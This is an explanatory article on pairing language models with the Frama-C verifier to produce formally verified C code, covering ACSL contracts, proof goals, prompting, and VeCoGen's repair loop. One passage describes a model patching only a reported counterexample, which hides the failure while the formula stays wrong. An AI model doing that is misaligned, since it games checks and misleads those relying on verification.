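# Writing formally verified C code with language models and verifier feedback

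## What does it mean for a C program to be formally verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of its required behaviour. This description, called a formal specification, consists of logical formulas, so software can check a program against it. Engineers use formal verification mostly where a fault could kill someone or cost a lot of money, as in aircraft, power plants and vehicles. Much of the code in these systems is written in C, which gives programmers direct access to memory and little protection from their own mistakes.

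Large language models write C quickly, but the code isn't guaranteed to be correct. Researchers have therefore paired them with verifiers. A model writes a C function to meet an existing specification, and a verifier tries to prove that it does. If the proof fails, the verifier's report goes into a new prompt and the model tries again. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that automates this process. How far the tool's output can be trusted depends on what the verifier proves, which is easiest to see with a function small enough to work through by hand.

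### Testing and proof

Suppose a C function is meant to add two whole numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1000, and store the sum at a memory address supplied by the caller, but the programmer has typed `|`, C's bitwise OR, instead of `+`. The OR of two numbers equals their sum whenever no binary digit is 1 in both of them. The function therefore passes a tester's checks on 1 and 2, 5 and 10, and 100 and 3, giving the correct sums of 3, 15 and 103, but it gives 1 instead of 2 when x and y are both 1.

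With inputs this small, the tester could try every pair. There are 1,001 × 1,001 = 1,002,001 pairs, and a computer can test them all in well under a second. Without the limit of 1000, two 32-bit integers form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second. A proof treats x and y as symbols, as school algebra does, so it covers every pair at once. Its difficulty depends on the shape of the formulas and hardly at all on the number of inputs.

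### The contract

Frama-C is an open-source platform for analysing C programs, developed at the French research institute CEA List. Its specification language is ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language. The project's short introduction, Frama-C's *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, centres on the function contract, a set of clauses that state what a function may assume, what it may change and what it must achieve. The contract sits in a comment above the function, so an ordinary compiler ignores it.

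Sevenhuijsen and colleagues introduce ACSL with a contract for the adding function, which they call `add_positive`. With names added to three of the clauses, and with a body of one line, it looks like this:

```c
/*@ requires bounds:  0 <= x <= 1000 && 0 <= y <= 1000;
    requires pointer: \valid(result);
    assigns *result;
    ensures sum:      *result == x + y;
*/
void add_positive(int x, int y, int *result)
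{
    *result = x + y;
}
```

The `requires` clauses oblige the caller to pass two numbers in the stated range and a valid pointer, `result`, which is the address of a memory cell that the program can safely read and write. The value stored at that address is written `*result`. If a caller passes 5000 for x, the contract places no obligation on the function. The `assigns` clause lists the memory that the function may change, which here is only `*result`. The `ensures` clause gives the condition that must hold when the function returns.

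Frama-C's ACSL reference manual specifies that x and y in an `ensures` clause stand for the values the caller passed in, so a body that set its own copies of x and y to zero and then stored zero would not satisfy the contract. It also defines the `+` in a contract as ordinary mathematical addition, with no largest number. The `+` in the C body works on fixed-width machine integers, and this difference causes most of the trouble in this example.

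### From code to proof goals

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues call a C program formally verified once automatic provers have proved every statement, or proof goal, that two Frama-C plugins generate from its code and contract. The WP ("weakest precondition") plugin produces goals from the contract, and the RTE ("runtime error") plugin adds checks against crashes and undefined operations.

The weakest precondition of a statement is the least demanding condition that must hold before the statement runs for a given condition Q to hold afterwards. Baudin, Bobot and colleagues (2026), in *WP Plug-in Manual*, give the example of the assignment `x = x + 1` with the condition x > 0 required afterwards. Replacing x by x + 1 in that condition gives x + 1 > 0, which is what must hold beforehand. Every simple assignment works by the same substitution. In a longer function, WP starts from the condition at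 the end and moves back through the statements one by one, until it has a condition W on the state at the function's entry. If P stands for all the `requires` clauses together, what remains to prove is

P ⟹ W

and a proof of it shows that every call which respects P, and which returns without a runtime error, ends with Q true.

For `add_positive` there is one statement to step back through:

- Condition required at the end (Q): `*result` = x + y
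- Statement: `*result = x + y;`
- Condition required at the start (W), after substituting for `*result`: x + y = x + y

The goal for the `ensures` clause is therefore "if x and y lie between 0 and 1000 and the pointer is valid, then x + y = x + y", which is true regardless of the premise. With the mistyped operator, the conclusion would be (x | y) = x + y, which is false for x = y = 1. A false goal has no proof, so verification would fail on the typo that three tests missed.

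The `assigns` clause yields one goal for each memory cell that the body writes. This body writes `*result`, which the clause lists, so the goal is trivial to prove. WP's check is stricter than the clause's official meaning. ACSL allows a function to overwrite an unlisted cell if it restores the old value before returning. WP only compares the cells written with the cells listed, so it rejects a function that uses an unlisted global variable as scratch space and then restores it. Baudin and colleagues describe this method as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never accepts a violation but rejects some correct functions.

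Storing a value through an invalid pointer may crash the program or silently damage other data. *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation* (Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard, 2026) explains that the RTE plugin places an assertion before every write through a pointer, here `\valid(result)`. The contract already includes this condition as a `requires` clause, so the proof is immediate. Without that clause, the assertion would be unprovable, because nothing would rule out a null pointer.

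Baudin and colleagues show why these extra checks matter with a function that swaps two integers through pointers. They first give it a contract with only two `ensures` clauses and run WP alone. WP proves all four goals, even though the function would misbehave on an invalid pointer. They then require valid pointers, add an `assigns` clause and switch on the RTE checks, leaving the C code unchanged. WP now generates ten goals and proves them all, and because four of them check individual reads and writes of memory, this second result also covers pointer safety.

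The remaining danger in `add_positive` is overflow. On common machines an `int` has 32 bits and holds values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a signed addition falls outside that range, the C standard leaves the behaviour undefined. Most machines wrap around to a negative number, but a compiler may lawfully produce code that does something else. RTE therefore inserts two assertions before the addition:

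- −2,147,483,648 ≤ x + y
- x + y ≤ 2,147,483,647

The contract's bounds put the sum between 0 and 2000, and both assertions follow.

The proof of the `ensures` clause also depends on these two goals. By default, WP translates signed addition in the C code as addition over unbounded integers, which is why the two sides of x + y = x + y matched. The translation is faithful only if no overflow occurs, and WP assumes that none does. When run without RTE, it prints a warning about missing guards and continues.

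Frama-C adds two more goals by default, that the function terminates and that it does not exit the whole program. Both hold because the body has no loops or calls. That makes seven goals for one line of C. A loop would also need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it.

### Removing the upper bounds

Suppose the contract no longer includes the limit of 1000 and requires only x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The goal for the `ensures` clause is still x + y = x + y, and the `assigns` and pointer goals do not involve the limit. The lower overflow goal also holds, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

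The upper bound, x + y ≤ 2,147,483,647, does not follow from x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. It fails exactly when the sum is 2,147,483,648 or more, for instance when x = 2,147,483,647 and y = 1, or when x and y are both 1,073,741,824. Just under half of all pairs of non-negative 32-bit integers overflow when added, but a tester who tried only numbers below a billion would never see an overflow.

WP alone would prove every goal it generated for this version, because it would treat the addition as unbounded. Only the RTE checks reveal the failure, so a claim that "WP verified the function" means little unless the reader knows whether those checks were on.

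The fault lies in the contract. It requires an `int` cell to hold the true mathematical sum, and for the pairs above no `int` can hold that sum, so no body that returns could satisfy the contract. A language model allowed to change only the code could keep trying indefinitely without success. Limiting each number to at most 1,073,741,823 would fix the contract, as would a single clause requiring x + y ≤ 2,147,483,647. That clause works because addition in an ACSL contract cannot overflow. A contract can also demand too little, and then a verified program may still be useless.

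### What the solvers return

WP relies on external solvers to prove most goals. It first runs each goal through its internal simplifier, Qed, which proves easy cases such as x + y = x + y. It then sends the remaining goals through an intermediate platform named Why3 to the solvers, which are automatic theorem provers that search for proofs without human guidance. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues use three solvers, Alt-Ergo, CVC4 and Z3, because their strengths differ. Only one solver needs to prove each goal, and in its normal mode WP cancels the other attempts once one succeeds.

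A solver of this kind typically works by looking for a counterexample. Given the goal P ⟹ W, it searches for values that make P true and W false, and if it can show that there are none, it has proved the goal. The search may take very long. No algorithm can settle every statement about whole numbers that involves multiplication, so some limit is unavoidable, and WP's default is short: two seconds and about a gigabyte of memory per attempt. The main verdicts are these:

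| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Valid | The solver found a proof; the goal holds for every input that the contract allows |
| Unknown | The solver stopped without a proof |
| Timeout | The time limit ran out |
| Stepout | The solver reached a limit on its number of internal steps |
| Failed | The run itself went wrong |

Only "valid" settles whether a goal is true. The other four verdicts could mean that the goal is false or just hard to prove, and WP has no ordinary verdict meaning "this program is wrong". Users can ask some solvers for a counterexample when the answer is unknown. For the overflow goal, a pair such as 2,147,483,647 and 1 would work, as anyone can confirm by adding them. But Baudin and colleagues caution that the values a solver returns may not be enough to make the goal false, so a suggested counterexample needs checking before anyone concludes that the code is wrong.

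A correct program can fail verification if the solver reaches its time or step limit, as Sevenhuijsen and colleagues note when discussing the limits of their experiment. A slower computer can be enough to change the result from "valid" to "timeout". Their test problems need no loops, and the longest of the tool's successful solutions has only 14 lines, yet verifying a successful solution took between 0.8 and 15.1 seconds.

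As a safeguard, they checked that a known correct solution to each of their 15 problems passed the verifier. This shows that each contract has at least one provable solution, which rules out impossible contracts like the unbounded `add_positive`. Other correct solutions may still fail, because the solver may quickly prove one function but run out of time on another that computes the same result differently. The model therefore has to write code that is both correct and easy to prove correct, and the verifier's response does not always show which requirement the code failed to meet.

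### How a language model produces a candidate

A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software running it selects one token according to those scores. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it selects a special stop token. Generating a C function takes dozens or hundreds of these selections.

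The setting called temperature governs how random each selection is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of selecting that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. This is the softmax function. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores are divided by T before anything else happens, so a small T stretches the differences between them and a large T shrinks them.

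Suppose the model has just written the opening brace of `add_positive`, and only three tokens can come next: `*`, to start a direct assignment to `*result`; `int`, to start declaring a helper variable; and `if`, to start a test of the inputs. Let their scores be 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | `*` (score 2) | `int` (score 1) | `if` (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0000002% |
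| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At temperature 1, about one function in three would start with a token other than the most likely one. At 0.1, about one in 22,000 would. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

Small differences at each step compound over a whole function. If 40 tokens in a row each had the same three scores, the chance of picking the highest-scoring token every time would be about 99.8% at temperature 0.1 and about one in twelve million at temperature 1. Real scores are usually more lopsided, since C's grammar often leaves one sensible next token, and functions sampled at temperature 1 do repeat each other. Candidates requested at temperature 0 come out nearly identical because they all start from the same prompt and so get the same scores and the same token at every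 step. Most of the remaining variation comes from slight rounding differences in the hardware, which can tip a near-tie between two tokens.

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues set up their tool to produce varied candidates. By default it uses temperature 1 and requests ten candidates per call. In the one configuration with temperature 0, they request a single candidate, reasoning that more would vary little. Variety helps because only one candidate needs to have all its goals proved, so each different function is another chance to succeed, while copies of a rejected function add nothing. Failed candidates only use computing time.

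## How is a model prompted to write C code that the verifier will accept?

Every candidate in a call starts from the same prompt, so the prompt largely determines which functions the model is likely to write. VeCoGen, the tool that Sevenhuijsen and colleagues built, uses a template with the same general wording for every problem and inserts the material that describes the required function.

### The parts of the prompt

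| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A sentence telling the model that it is an expert software engineer | Steers the model towards professional code |
| Worked example | A different problem, with its English description, contract, signature and a correct C function | Shows the task and the form of the answer |
| Specification | The English description, ACSL contract and signature of the function wanted | Defines the problem |
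| Constraints | Instructions on how to use the specification, including a ban on loops | Keeps the code within what Frama-C can prove without help |
| Closing instruction | A request for verified C code that follows both descriptions | Tells the model to start writing |

A repair prompt has the same parts plus a failed candidate and feedback on it. The tool also takes unit tests for each problem, but it keeps them out of the prompt and uses them only to choose which failed candidate to repair.

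The signature fixes the function's name and parameters. The contract refers to the parameters by name, so a function with different parameter names would not match it.

Prompting with one worked example is called one-shot prompting, and prompting with none is called zero-shot. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a model shown a contract followed by a bare C function is likely to answer the next contract in the same form. The form matters because software has to compile and verify the reply. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues wrote their example by hand and used it unchanged for every problem.

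GPT-3.5-turbo, the tool's default model, solved 13 of 15 test problems with or without the example, but removing the example raised the total time from 3,722 to about 5,400 seconds. The slowdown is weak evidence that the example helps, because the two unsolved problems took 2,346 of the 3,722 seconds in the default run, and one of them took 1,256. With sampling at temperature 1, a single problem that happens to need several more rounds could account for much of the difference.

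The ban on loops exists because the verifier would need a loop invariant for each one, and writing an invariant usually takes an expert. Without loops, the solvers can work on whatever the model writes. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues add that safety-critical software often avoids loops already, since MISRA-C, a widely used set of rules for such code, restricts them to keep running times predictable.

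The ban on loops is only an instruction in the prompt, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not always follow it. In one of the two unsolved problems, the program must compute the smallest possible number of failed exams from the number of exams n and the total of the marks k. The answer is 3n − k, or 0 if that is negative. The model repeatedly wrote loops for this problem. Its final candidate had no loop but computed (k + 1) / 2, which does not depend on n. For four exams and a total of 12, it gives six failed exams instead of none.

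Other tools also limit the form of the code to make proofs easier. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, by Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, describes SynVer, a system that restricts the syntax of candidate programs. One model writes the C code, and a second helps construct a proof for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### When the English and the contract disagree

VeCoGen's inputs must be consistent with one another, but they aren't in Sevenhuijsen and colleagues' example of an adding function. The English description allows x and y to take values from 1 to 10⁶, while the contract allows 0 to 1000.

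For addition this is harmless. The body `*result = x + y;` is right under both descriptions, and even the largest sum that the English allows, 2,000,000, fits easily in an `int`. Less direct solutions could go wrong in two ways:

- A function that returns early when x or y is below 1 would follow the English, which promises positive numbers. It would fail verification, because the contract requires a correct sum when x is 0.
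- A function that stores 0 whenever x exceeds 1000 would pass verification, because the contract rules out such inputs. It would give the wrong answer for x = 5000, which the English allows.

The model is given both the English description and the contract, but the verifier checks the code only against the contract. The first mismatch wastes attempts because the verifier rejects code that is correct by the English description. The second is worse because it produces a verified program that does not do what the description says.

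### The test problems

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues built VeCoSet, a set of 15 problems, to test the tool. The problems come from Code4Bench, a public collection drawn from the programming competition website Codeforces. A problem qualified if it had an accepted C solution consisting of a single function without loops, and if an expert could write its ACSL contract within three hours. The researchers chose the 15 at random from the 77 problems that qualified.

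Codeforces programs read their input as text and print their answer, which is awkward to specify in a contract. The researchers therefore turned each solution into a function that takes every input as a parameter and writes every output through a pointer. One function takes a number N and stores half of it, rounded up. They left the English descriptions unchanged, so the model had to translate a description of a program that reads and prints into a function with the given signature.

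The contracts were written by hand, and a second expert checked that each was complete and matched the intended behaviour. This protects against contracts that accept a program that does the wrong thing, an error the verifier cannot detect.

The problems are small, and Codeforces rates them easy to medium. The median reference solution has 9 lines and the longest has 20. The contracts have a median of 25 lines and a maximum of 50, so the person who writes the contract typically writes more lines than the model does.

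### English, ACSL or both

The researchers next ran the tool with different descriptions in the prompt. Each time, they verified the code against the ACSL contract, whether or not the prompt included the contract.

| Description in the prompt | Solved at first | Solved after repair | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and ACSL | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 3,722 s |
| English only | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 5,447 s |
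| ACSL only | 7 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10,538 s |

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues conclude that English is crucial because language models learn mainly from natural-language text. They also conclude that the combination is best because it solves the most problems in the least time.

The claim about time depends on one problem, Home Numbers. The tool spent 2,892 seconds on it with English alone but solved it in 129 with the default prompt. Without that problem, the English-only run was faster, taking 2,555 seconds against 3,593 for the combined run. The two prompts also solved the same number of problems in the end, and the difference of one problem at the start could easily be chance. These results give little reason to think adding the contract helped GPT-3.5-turbo.

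The drop from 13 to 8 without the English is larger, but the sample is only 15 problems. If the eight problems solved from ACSL alone were all among the 13, the two prompts would differ on five problems, all in favour of the one with English. If the prompts were equally good, all five differences would favour the same prompt in one experiment out of 16. A real effect is therefore likely but not established.

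If the effect is real, the model may have understood English better than ACSL, or it may have recognised the problems. Codeforces descriptions and solutions have been public for years, so GPT-3.5-turbo may have seen them during training. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited because their contracts were new. But this argument applies only to the ACSL-only runs. A familiar English description could still have led the model to recall a solution, which would make English look more useful than it would be for new code.

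Newer models show no such need for English. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on Dafny, a language with built-in support for proofs, and on Rust with the Verus verifier, which adds similar support. The models received a formal specification and up to five attempts per task. On about 157 tasks in each language, the researchers compared prompts with and without an added English description. When the English was added, the share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. GPT-5 did worse with the English in both languages, and the researchers found no statistically significant benefit overall.

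Better models are one likely reason for the contrast with VeCoGen. The tasks also differ. In Dafny and Verus, the model has to write loop invariants and other proof hints along with the code, and Bursuc and colleagues report that models write the code easily but struggle with the proofs. An English description of what a function does gives little guidance on proving it correct. VeCoSet's loop-free functions need no such hints, so the main difficulty is working out what to compute, and a plain description can help with that.

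### Prompts for production code

Researchers at Scania, the Swedish truck manufacturer, have tested similar prompts on code that no public model could have memorised. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposes a framework called spec2code, in which compilers, verifiers and other checkers give feedback to a model. The experiment tested only the framework's first step, with one prompt, one program and no repair.

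They used three modules from Scania's trucks. One warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, one controls the brake lights, and one activates a backup when the power steering fails. A scheduler calls each module's main function every 10 milliseconds. The function reads its inputs, computes new values and writes its outputs.

The researchers described each module at three levels. The high-level text for the brake lights is a single rule, that a brake light request must turn on the truck's lights. The low-level text gives conditions for this, for example that the brake lights should be enabled if the truck is in normal operation, or in an emergency state with limited functions, and the supply voltage is not low. The ACSL version puts the same condition into logic. With shorter names, it reads:

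```c
(state == NORMAL || state == LIMITED_EMERGENCY)
    && voltage != LOW  ==>  brake_light == TRUE
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies". Here the formal requirement follows the English almost word for word, and much of its meaning comes from its variable names.

The prompt gave the model the role of a verification engineer experienced in safe embedded C and ACSL, which is more specific than the role in VeCoGen's prompt. It included instructions not to change the specifications or header files and not to explain the code. It also listed ten published rules for safety-critical code, such as avoiding recursion and giving every loop a fixed bound. The rest of the prompt contained the specification, the type definitions, the declared variables and the function's signature.

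Patil and colleagues describe their design as zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt gives no worked example but adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" so that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Their printed template for high-level text has no such sentence, and its ban on explanations would discourage visible reasoning. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

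Three kinds of description can be combined in seven ways. With two models and three modules, that gave 42 programs, each sampled once at temperature 0.8. Twelve of them passed verification completely:

| Module | Lines in the original | ACSL requirements | Verified with GPT-4-turbo | Verified with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power steering backup | 150 | 5 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Steering fluid warning | 200 | 10 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
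| Brake lights | 400 | 17 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The paper's detailed results include at least one fully proved program for every module, although its conclusion mentions verified code for only two.

High-level text alone never produced a verified program. This is unsurprising, because it leaves out details a model cannot guess, such as the brake lights' rule about supply voltage. Each of the other six combinations, including ACSL alone, low-level English alone and all three descriptions together, produced two verified programs out of six, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them. The only verified steering fluid program came from ACSL alone and the only verified brake light program from English alone, but with one sample per combination, another run could easily have reversed this.

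This fits the suspicion that English seemed more useful in VeCoGen's experiment than it really was because of memorised problems, but other explanations are possible because the numbers are small and the variable names are revealing.

The failures to compile show a clearer pattern. GPT-4-turbo's programs all compiled, but seven of GPT-3.5's 21 did not, and all seven came from prompts with low-level text. Five of six programs failed to compile when the prompt included that text without ACSL, compared with two of six when it included both. One plausible reason is that the English sentences describe quantities without giving their exact names in the code, so the model invents names, whereas an ACSL contract contains the exact ones.

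Some contracts also contained ghost variables, which exist only for the proof and have no effect on the running program. An engineer might use one to name a value that the real code keeps in a local variable. The models often misused ghost variables, for instance by treating them as ordinary variables, and the code then failed verification. Patil and colleagues therefore replaced them all with real variables before prompting. They had also replaced the modules' calls to a shared database with ordinary global variables. These changes made the task considerably simpler than writing a module that could be used in a truck without modification.

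### Why some modules are so much harder

A year later, *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger experiment, again on three industrial modules but with ten models. The experiment used zero-shot and one-shot prompting, each with and without chain-of-thought. Of the 800 programs generated for each module, 540 (about 68%) passed functional verification for one module, 59 (about 7%) for another and 46 (about 6%) for the third.

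As in the 2024 experiment, most of the successes came from one module. The power steering backup accounted for ten of the twelve verified programs in 2024, and the easiest module accounted for 540 of 645 in 2025. The same models and techniques produced the programs for all three modules, so the difference in successes must come from the modules and their specifications.

Size is one likely cause, because every goal must be proved and the chance of complete success falls quickly as requirements accumulate. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would meet all of 5 requirements 59% of the time and all of 17 only 17% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but in 2024 three of the brake light programs counted as failures despite satisfying 39 of their 40 goals.

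Information missing from the specification may matter even more. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) compared a gearbox module with a version of the steering fluid module that kept its database calls. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o without repair. Their prompts contained the natural-language requirements, header files, type definitions and usually a list of permitted outside calls. They do not list the ACSL contracts among the prompts' contents.

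Both models wrote gearbox code that passed functional verification in under 20 seconds. For the steering fluid module, all three reported programs hit the 600-second limit, although WP proved all 80 goals for Scania's own version in about 8 seconds. A timeout does not show that a program is wrong. Longer code can be harder to prove, and Sonnet's two attempts had 179 and 183 lines, compared with 88 in Scania's version. But GPT-4o's attempt also timed out, and it had only 83 lines.

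The steering fluid module has to keep track of earlier calls and the gearbox module does not, which helps to explain this. At each call, the gearbox module checks whether certain conditions hold and, if so, blocks two valves. The steering fluid module has a timer that goes up when the fluid reading is low and down when it is not. It turns the warning light on only when the timer reaches a threshold and off only when the timer returns to zero, so that a brief false reading does not make the light flicker. It also behaves differently the first time it runs after the truck starts. A model has to get all of these rules right across many calls.

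The written requirements for this module were poor, and Amilon and colleagues struggled to turn them into ACSL. The requirements also relied on unstated Scania conventions, such as the meaning of a status field that accompanies each value in the database. The researchers could check the existing code for these conventions, but the models had only the prompt, and telling a model to think step by step cannot supply a convention that the prompt leaves out.

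Filling these gaps takes time. Amilon and colleagues spent about two person-weeks per module writing the specifications and checking them against the existing code, while VeCoSet had a three-hour limit per contract. Patil and colleagues had already asked whether completing the specifications might take more effort than generating the code saves.

The 2025 totals give less guidance on prompting techniques because they pool all forty combinations of model and technique. If each combination produced 20 programs per module, the 59 successes could have been spread across all forty or come from only three. Success on the easiest module must have been broader. Two techniques would have produced only 400 programs between them, so at least three of the four must have led to some of the 540 verified ones. Code generation for that module therefore did not depend on one particular technique, but the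 totals do not show which techniques worked best. Similarly, VeCoGen solved the same number of problems with and without the worked example.

### Rules that the contract does not cover

Scania's code also has to follow rules about how it is written, called non-functional requirements. A function can satisfy its contract and still break these rules. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues used an industrial code checker and human reviewers to check the 2025 programs for violations. The programs often followed the rules. When they didn't, they typically broke a rule that a function should read each input once and write each output once, or a rule that each variable should be visible only in the code that needs it.

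The first rule matters because other software runs alongside the module. Suppose that a function checks a fluid level and then records it:

```c
if (read_level() < LIMIT)
    record(read_level());
```

If the level changes between the two calls, the function may record a value above the limit as though it were below. Reading the level once into a local variable avoids this. A contract that treats the level as constant while the function runs will accept both versions, so the verifier's feedback won't steer the model toward the safer one.

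The rule about variables mainly helps people who later read or edit the code. A variable that only one block uses can be declared at the top of the file without affecting any result, but other functions in the file could then change it by mistake. WP would accept these writes as long as the contract allowed them.

A prompt can state such rules directly, as the 2024 prompt did in asking for the smallest possible scope for data, but a separate check is needed to see whether the model obeys. Amilon and colleagues wrote 17 rules on how a module may call other modules and handle data, partly in response to violations in the 2025 programs, and built a tool called VerNFR that checks most of them. They left the rules out of their prompts, yet all six programs in their reported results passed the tool's checks, including two from prompts without the list of permitted calls. They suspect that the header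 files helped, because the function names in them often describe each function's purpose. But none of the 17 rules requires a single read or a single write, so these results do not show that newer models have stopped making the most typical mistake of 2025.

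## How does a failed proof become the next prompt?

When none of the first ten candidates verifies, VeCoGen picks one of them, puts it into a new prompt with the error report on it, and asks the model for ten improved versions. Written out as an algorithm, the procedure that Sevenhuijsen and colleagues describe looks like this:

```
 1  prompt = role + worked example + specification
             + constraints + closing instruction
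 2  for round = 0, 1, ..., 10:
 3      ask the model for 10 candidates
 4      for each candidate:
 5          compile it with GCC
 6          if it compiles, run WP and RTE on it
 7          if they prove every goal, return it and stop
 8      best   = candidates passing the largest share of unit tests
 9      parent = a random member of best
10      prompt = the parts in line 1 + parent + feedback on parent
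11  return the last candidate, unverified
```

Round 0 is the initial generation and the other ten rounds are for repair, so the tool checks at most 110 candidates per problem. The repair prompt introduces the failed program with "The following code does not complete the verification process:".

The feedback comes from either the compiler or the verifier, because a program that doesn't compile never reaches WP. A program that doesn't compile also fails every unit test, so the tool sends one back for repair only if no candidate in the batch passes any test.

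Sevenhuijsen and colleagues show the model only one failed program because several could overwhelm it with conflicting information. For example, one candidate might use the wrong formula while another has the right formula but overflows, so their error reports would require different changes. They choose the program that does best on the tests, hoping to reach a verified one quickly. But all ten new candidates start from the same parent, so a poor choice can waste the whole round.

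### One round on the Exams problem

*Exams* is one of the two problems that VeCoGen's default model did not solve. In the copy on a Beijing Jiaotong University website, a student gets a whole-number mark from 2 to 5 in each of n exams, and the marks must add up to exactly k. A mark of 2 is a fail, and the task is to find the smallest possible number of failed exams.

The Codeforces solution starts by giving every exam a 3, for a total of 3n. If k is at least 3n, the student can reach k by raising marks where needed, without failing any exam. If k is smaller, the total must fall by 3n − k. Each exam can lose only one mark, from 3 to 2, so 3n − k exams must be fails. The answer is therefore max(0, 3n − k).

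The model's last candidate was `*out = (k + 1) / 2;`. Integer division in C drops the fraction, so for n = 4 and k = 8 this correctly gives 4. For n = 4 and k = 10 it gives 5, which is more fails than there are exams. The correct answer is 2.

The formula is correct only when k = 2n, that is, when the student fails everything. Every valid total is at least 2n, so (k + 1) / 2 is always at least n, but the correct answer is less than n unless k = 2n. Testing only cases with k = 2n would not reveal the error.

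How much a model could learn about this mistake depends on the feedback:

| Kind of feedback | Content for this candidate |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The code does not verify |
| Unproved goal | The solvers found no proof of the postcondition on `*out` |
| Failed unit test | For n = 4 and k = 10, the function gives 5 instead of 2 |
| Counterexample | The contract allows n = 4 and k = 10, but the function then stores 5 where the contract requires 2 |

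If the postcondition is the only goal the solvers haven't proved, the function writes only where it may and does not overflow, so any error must be in the value it stores. But the model still has no information about which inputs cause the failure or how far off the result is. The value may even be correct, because solvers also run out of time on true goals.

A counterexample settles that question. It contains the same numbers as the failed test, but someone had to think of the test in advance. A solver can look for a counterexample using only the code and the contract. With n = 4 and k = 10 in the prompt, the model could infer that an answer of 5 can't be right for four exams and that its formula ignores n.

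Sevenhuijsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the forbidden loops that the model kept writing, although its last candidate has none. Both observations can be true, because the tool returns whichever candidate came last, and that may not resemble the others. A loop could even have given the right answer:

```c
int fails = 0;
while (3 * n - fails > k)
    fails++;
*out = fails;
```

This code is correct for every valid n and k. Without a loop invariant, however, WP can infer at most that the loop condition is false at the end, so `fails` is at least 3n − k. It can't rule out that `fails` is larger, so the postcondition stays unproved.

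The model would then get the same unproved postcondition for the loop as for `(k + 1) / 2`, although `(k + 1) / 2` needs a new formula and the loop needs only an invariant or a loop-free rewrite. The loop would also pass every unit test, so VeCoGen would choose it as the parent and include it in the next prompt. This may be why loops kept reappearing, but confirming it would require the logs of the run.

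### What the feedback contains

VeCoGen uses two kinds of feedback. By default, it gives the model the compiler's errors or information about the unproved goals. In the experiment that left the contract out of the prompt, the feedback was only that the code did not verify, with a request to improve it. More detail would have been hard to use, since the model had never seen the contract clauses that the goals came from.

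Repair solved three more problems in that experiment and four more in the default one, a difference far too small to show that the detail helped.

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues say that earlier repair systems relied on counterexamples. They use unproved goals instead, partly because WP does not supply reliable counterexamples. Bounded model checkers, another family of tools, search for a run of the program that goes wrong within a fixed number of steps. If they find one, they can report the inputs and the line where the failure occurs.

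A model can also respond to a counterexample by patching only that case. Adding `if (n == 4 && k == 10) *out = 2;` to the Exams candidate would remove the reported failure but leave the formula wrong. The verifier would still reject the new version, since k = 11 fails, but the round would be wasted.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Researchers were using verifier feedback to generate programs long before language models could write code. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a synthesizer proposes a program that gives the right result on every example collected so far. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If it finds one, that input is added to the examples, and the synthesizer proposes a new program that fits them all.

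The proposing software needs a limited set of programs to search. In sketching, a version of the method due to Armando Solar-Lezama, a developer writes part of the program and leaves gaps for the software to fill. For Exams, the developer might write max(0, a·n + b·k + c) and leave the whole numbers a, b and c open. Starting from one example, a run could go like this:

| Examples so far | Proposed formula | Counterexample |
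|---|---|---|
| n = 4, k = 8 gives 4 | max(0, n) | n = 4, k = 10: the formula gives 4, but the answer is 2 |
| also n = 4, k = 10 gives 2 | max(0, 12 − k) | n = 5, k = 10: the formula gives 2, but the answer is 5 |
| also n = 5, k = 10 gives 5 | max(0, 3n − k) | None exists |

After the second row, both examples have n = 4, so a formula that ignores n can still fit them. The third example rules out such formulas, leaving 3n − k as the only expression of the given form that fits. Each counterexample eliminates at least the formula that produced it, so if a, b and c can take only finitely many values, the search must end, either by finding a correct formula or by showing that the sketch has none.

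VeCoGen's loop has the same outline but no such guarantee. The language model may ignore the feedback or return a program that failed two rounds earlier, and 110 candidates were not enough to solve Exams. However, VeCoGen doesn't need anyone to supply a sketch. The sketch used here was easy to write only because the answer was already known, and guessing the structure of a solution is much of the work of finding it.

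### Outside critics

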